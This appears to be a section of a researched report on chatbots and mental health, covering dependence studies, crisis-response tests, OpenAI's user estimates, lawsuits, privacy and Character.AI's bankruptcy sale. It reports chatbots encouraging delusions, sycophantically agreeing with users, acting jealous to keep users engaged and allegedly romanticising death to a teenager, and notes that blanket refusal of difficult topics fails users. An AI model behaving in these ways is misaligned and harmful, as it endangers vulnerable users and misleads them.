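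Other researchers think the comparison with addiction is useful. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) explains that psychiatrists' proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder require at least five of nine symptoms within 12 months. The symptoms include withdrawal, failed attempts to stop, lying about use and continuing despite known problems. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) adapted the criteria for generative AI and linked problematic use to emotional vulnerability more than to practical reliance. Someone who depends on ChatGPT for work may therefore be at less risk of problematic use than someone who depends on it for comfort.

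Better evidence would come from following people for a year or more as they use chatbots freely. Researchers could record how long people intend to talk each evening and how long they actually do, whether they try to cut down and fail, and whether they lose sleep, miss work or see less of their friends. Researchers would also need to measure any benefits, since a habit that helps someone cope with bereavement is different from one that continues after it has stopped helping.

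Researchers could also ask people who confide in chatbots to stop temporarily, to see whether distress fades after a few days and whether they turn to other people instead. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean workers gave up language models for four days and kept diaries, but the researchers deliberately studied only practical dependence. The two-week American trial described earlier also involved mostly practical use.

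Researchers would have to ask what a user's distress was about. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, was sad because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to: "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Taking the chatbot away would remove a source of comfort without giving that person a friend to talk to instead.

The chatbot's own behaviour could also affect whether a user becomes dependent. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) contrasts companions that act jealous or anxious when a user has other plans with ones that encourage the user to go. A woman who talks to an encouraging companion most nights, sleeps well and still sees her friends may rely on it without being dependent. A man who cancels plans to reassure a jealous companion, and has tried several times to stop using it, shows much clearer signs of dependence, even if both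 people would be equally sad to lose their companions.

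## Are the worries about reliability and privacy justified?

Both worries are justified. The best models now seem to handle conversations about suicide or psychosis better than models from early 2025 did, but weaker ones still miss signs of risk. Conversations with chatbots lack the legal protection that covers what a client tells a therapist. In the American survey by Park and colleagues, of the two worries, only doubts about reliability were associated with less interest in using a chatbot.

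### Asking a model to be a therapist

In early 2025, researchers tested GPT-4o and other models on situations that therapists commonly face. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) reports that the models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and answered some critical messages inappropriately, for instance by encouraging delusions. Larger and newer models had the same faults, so the researchers doubted that current safety training would remove them.

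They also argued that a therapeutic alliance requires a human being, with an identity and something at stake. Better training may well reduce stigma and unsafe replies, but it can't meet that requirement.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises two other studies from 2025 on how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Santos and colleagues had four licensed mental health professionals define five things a safe reply should do, then checked six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, against the list. The models did many of these things, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that OLMo, an open-source model, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicidal thinking, which is the opposite of what clinicians advise. Anna, the Czech woman who had to argue with a chatbot after a crisis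 line failed her, described much the same experience.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models in *Beyond Simulations*. They compared Ash, the mental health chatbot described earlier, with six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using test prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Ash gave potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, while the general-purpose models did so in 18% to 52% of theirs.

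Some of the researchers work for Ash's maker, so they have an interest in the result. Such prompts are meant to draw out bad replies, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything difficult would score very well on this test but badly on the one by Santos and colleagues.

The same team audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians confirmed no case in which the chatbot failed to give crisis resources to a user at risk of suicide, but they confirmed three in which it did not intervene over self-harm without suicidal intent. Those three were among the 800 conversations that reached this stage of the audit, a rate of 0.38% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1% to 1.1%). The true number of failures could be higher if earlier screening missed some.

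The most recent test, *K-Bench* (September 2026), is more encouraging about the leading models. It uses simulated patients, and its developers calibrated the scoring against clinicians' judgements. The leading models held supportive, coherent conversations and assessed several kinds of risk consistently. Weaker models repeatedly failed to ask the follow-up questions that show how much danger someone is in, such as whether they are alone and whether anyone else knows. A chatbot also needs to ask whether a person who writes "I can't do this any more" is talking about a job or about living.

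It is less clear whether newer models still express stigma. Simulated patients also don't reproduce some of the difficulties of real use, such as conversations that go on for months. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of long conversations in *Helping people when they need it most* and said it was working to keep ChatGPT's safeguards reliable in them. It also admitted that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

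### Why chatbots agree too much

Sycophancy is harder to spot than a missed crisis, because each agreeable reply can look kind and sensible on its own. As noted earlier, it comes from training on people's ratings of competing replies. Developers use these ratings to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the usual method, the odds that a rater prefers reply A to reply B are

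e^(score of A − score of B)

Suppose two replies differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The odds in its favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so it scores about 0.41 higher.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from how it wrote before. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

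where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally agreed half the time, its old odds were 1. With β at 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, and the chatbot agrees 98% of the time. With β at 0.5, it agrees 69% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot. Real replies differ in many ways at once, and developers now train against sycophancy, so the calculation shows how the habit can arise and not how common it is. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

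A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when the user has lost touch with reality. A man who has hardly slept for three days might write that his neighbours are sending him signals through their lights. A therapist would take his fear seriously without confirming the belief, and would ask about his sleep. A sycophantic chatbot might help him work out what the signals mean, which would add detail to the belief and seem to confirm it. The 2025 study of models as therapists describes sycophancy as the likely reason that they encouraged delusions, but this was an interpretation of the replies, and the experiments did not isolate its effect.

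When a chatbot agrees with users about their quarrels and worries, the harm is milder but affects many more people. Both a chatbot and a therapist have only one person's account of an argument, but the therapist can ask what the other person would say. An agreeable chatbot can also prolong rumination by giving the same reassurance every night.

Since users tend to like agreement, their high satisfaction in surveys is weak evidence that the advice was sound.

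### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. It also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of trouble. The table shows the estimates and the share of replies that met the company's own standards before and after the update.

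| Signs of | Weekly users | Met standards before | Met standards after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

These small shares of about 800 million weekly users come to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added together.

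The estimates are also rough, because detecting something rare produces many false alarms. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis, a system that finds 80% of them will flag 560. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others, it adds about 500 people who show no such signs. It would report 0.11% instead of 0.07%, and nearly half of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

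The weekly figure doesn't give an exact yearly one either. The share of people who showed signs of suicidal planning over a year must be between 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, and 7.8%, if they were different people each week. Nor do the estimates show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People in trouble may go to it for help, as the link noted earlier between suicidal thoughts and heavy use suggests.

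The test results come from an automated system applying OpenAI's definitions of a good reply. Clinicians recruited by the company reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the automated tests used an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so professionals sometimes differ on what a chatbot should do.

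OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in the standard safety tests for later models. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with its October 2025 figures, which makes those figures a poor baseline for judging whether the problem has since grown or shrunk.

### The lawsuits

Families of people who died have brought some of the most serious claims against chatbot companies. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information they used to harm themselves. Coordination means one judge handles the preliminary stages of similar cases together, and it is not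 a ruling on whether the claims are true.

The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which comes from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs. Other users grew attached to this model and later campaigned to keep it, and the warmth they miss may be what some families consider a defect.

The number of coordinated cases had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his father thought he was safe. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised death. They also allege that when Mathias mentioned suicide, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted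 emergency services.

Ending the conversation is close to what Santos and colleagues counted as a failure. Both criticisms make sense, because keeping someone talking helps if the replies are safe and a person can step in, but may do harm if neither is true. A chatbot that keeps talking but can't arrange help, as a therapist can when they fear for a client's life, takes on only part of a therapist's role.

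OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, the families suing OpenAI over deaths would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require proof of carelessness. The question was still in dispute at the start of December, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

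In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The court treated the app as a product when it allowed the claims to proceed, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). It did not find that the chatbot caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI later settled, which ended the dispute without deciding who was right. Stan adds that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

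State governments have also sued AI companies. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and Oregon (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026) have also sued OpenAI, bringing the total to at least eleven states by mid-November.

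The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, particularly parents, that ChatGPT was safe without a basis for saying so. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to keep people engaged and make them dependent. The training process described above would produce some sycophancy even if nobody intended it, so the states will need other evidence to prove a motive. A company could still be at fault if it knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

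The number of lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 800 million people at average risk, that would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have confided in it, and their families would find the conversations. Any deaths ChatGPT prevented would not lead to lawsuits. An individual case may still be strong, because a transcript can show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply, whatever its average effect on suicide risk.

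### Therapists make mistakes too

Defenders reply that critics compare chatbots with an ideal therapist, whereas real therapists misjudge risk, dislike some clients and sometimes do harm. In a national survey of people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, 5.2% of 14,587 respondents reported lasting bad effects. OpenAI's clinicians also disagreed with one another, so a chatbot can't match every professional's judgement at once.

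A therapist's mistake usually affects one client, whereas a fault in a popular model can affect millions of conversations in the same week. But OpenAI could also change how ChatGPT answers delusional messages with one update, much faster than anyone could retrain every therapist. Clients can complain about a therapist to a licensing board, while the families suing OpenAI are still arguing over which kind of law applies.

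The stronger reply is that many people would otherwise have no help, and for them a chatbot that sometimes gives poor advice could be better than nothing. This argument is most convincing for ordinary stress or a bad week, when a poor answer usually does little harm. It is much weaker for people developing psychosis, who are the least able to judge a chatbot's replies and the most likely to be harmed by them. A chatbot that supports their delusions may leave them worse off than having no help.

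Having no therapist doesn't make a conversation more private, though, and someone with nowhere else to turn may tell a chatbot more.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Two protections cover what people tell a therapist. One is the duty of confidentiality described earlier, which the federal health-privacy rules known as HIPAA reinforce for most American clinics and therapists. The other is privilege, a rule of evidence that generally stops a court from forcing a therapist to disclose what a client said. The US Supreme Court recognised this privilege for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, and states have their own versions, with various exceptions.

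A therapist's notes are normally protected from disclosure in a lawsuit, but conversations with ChatGPT are not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that these conversations have no equivalent privilege and that the company could have to produce them in a lawsuit. For example, if a man told ChatGPT that he felt guilty about how he had treated a former business partner who was now suing him, the partner's lawyers could ask for the conversation just as they could ask for his emails.

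HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, so outside court, a user's privacy depends mostly on the company's own privacy policy and on general consumer law. The policy may include strong protections, but the company can normally change them.

Therapy records aren't perfectly safe either. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen the records of some 33,000 clients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, tried to blackmail them individually. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Legal duties can't prevent every leak, but they give clients rights when one happens and bar the organisation from selling the records merely because it needs money.

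### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy has tested whether a chatbot company keeps its promises when it runs out of money. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or most of what it owned. Its most valuable assets included the app, the models and years of conversations.

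The dispute began over who should represent the users. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states had set nine conditions for protecting users' data, but the draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

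On 23 November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The conversations were linked to users' profiles and IP addresses, which can reveal roughly where someone is.

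The data also included risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged. A company that wants to protect suicidal users has to identify them, which creates a list that could do them great harm if the wrong people obtained it. A therapist's notes contain similar judgements, but the therapist has a duty to keep them confidential.

Character.AI's policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general argued that the proposed terms wouldn't require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and would let it pass the data on. They were also suspicious of the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was registered in Delaware one day before Character.AI selected it. The company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid, and the judge approved it as lead bidder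 on 24 November (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), up from the $10 million in the headline of Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals still need the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

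Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, and that user data will transfer so people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users will be glad of that. The company also says that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will transfer, which meets one of the states' main objections. But this depends on knowing who is under 18, and a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 when signing up could easily be missed. Roughly 19 million American accounts also remain in the sale.

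When a therapist takes over a practice, client records often transfer too, but the new therapist has the same duty of confidentiality as the old one. Under the terms Rijo described in mid-November, Character.AI's privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed. The judge could still attach conditions, so what the buyer may do with the chats was undecided in early December. Nobody has shown that the buyer intends to misuse them, but someone who confided in a "therapist" character in 2024 has little say over who holds that conversation now.

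### What the law says about AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions, but they can't let it make treatment decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada had passed a law earlier that year against presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. It requires them to disclose that they aren't human and restricts the sale of users' health information.

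These laws mainly govern what companies offer and how they describe it. They don't stop someone in Chicago from telling ChatGPT about her depression, because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy. By late 2026, states were suing the makers of general-purpose and companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Character.AI, under consumer-protection law. States can bring such suits however a company describes its chatbot, but only after the harm has happened, and the suits may take years.

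A ban on AI therapy therefore most restricts chatbots designed for treatment, which have better evidence from trials than general-purpose chatbots and gave fewer harmful replies in the test by Stamatis and colleagues. Illinois lawmakers had good reason to stop companies from presenting an untested program as a therapist. But a resident who can't find a therapist may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead, without a clinician's supervision or a therapist's duty of confidentiality.
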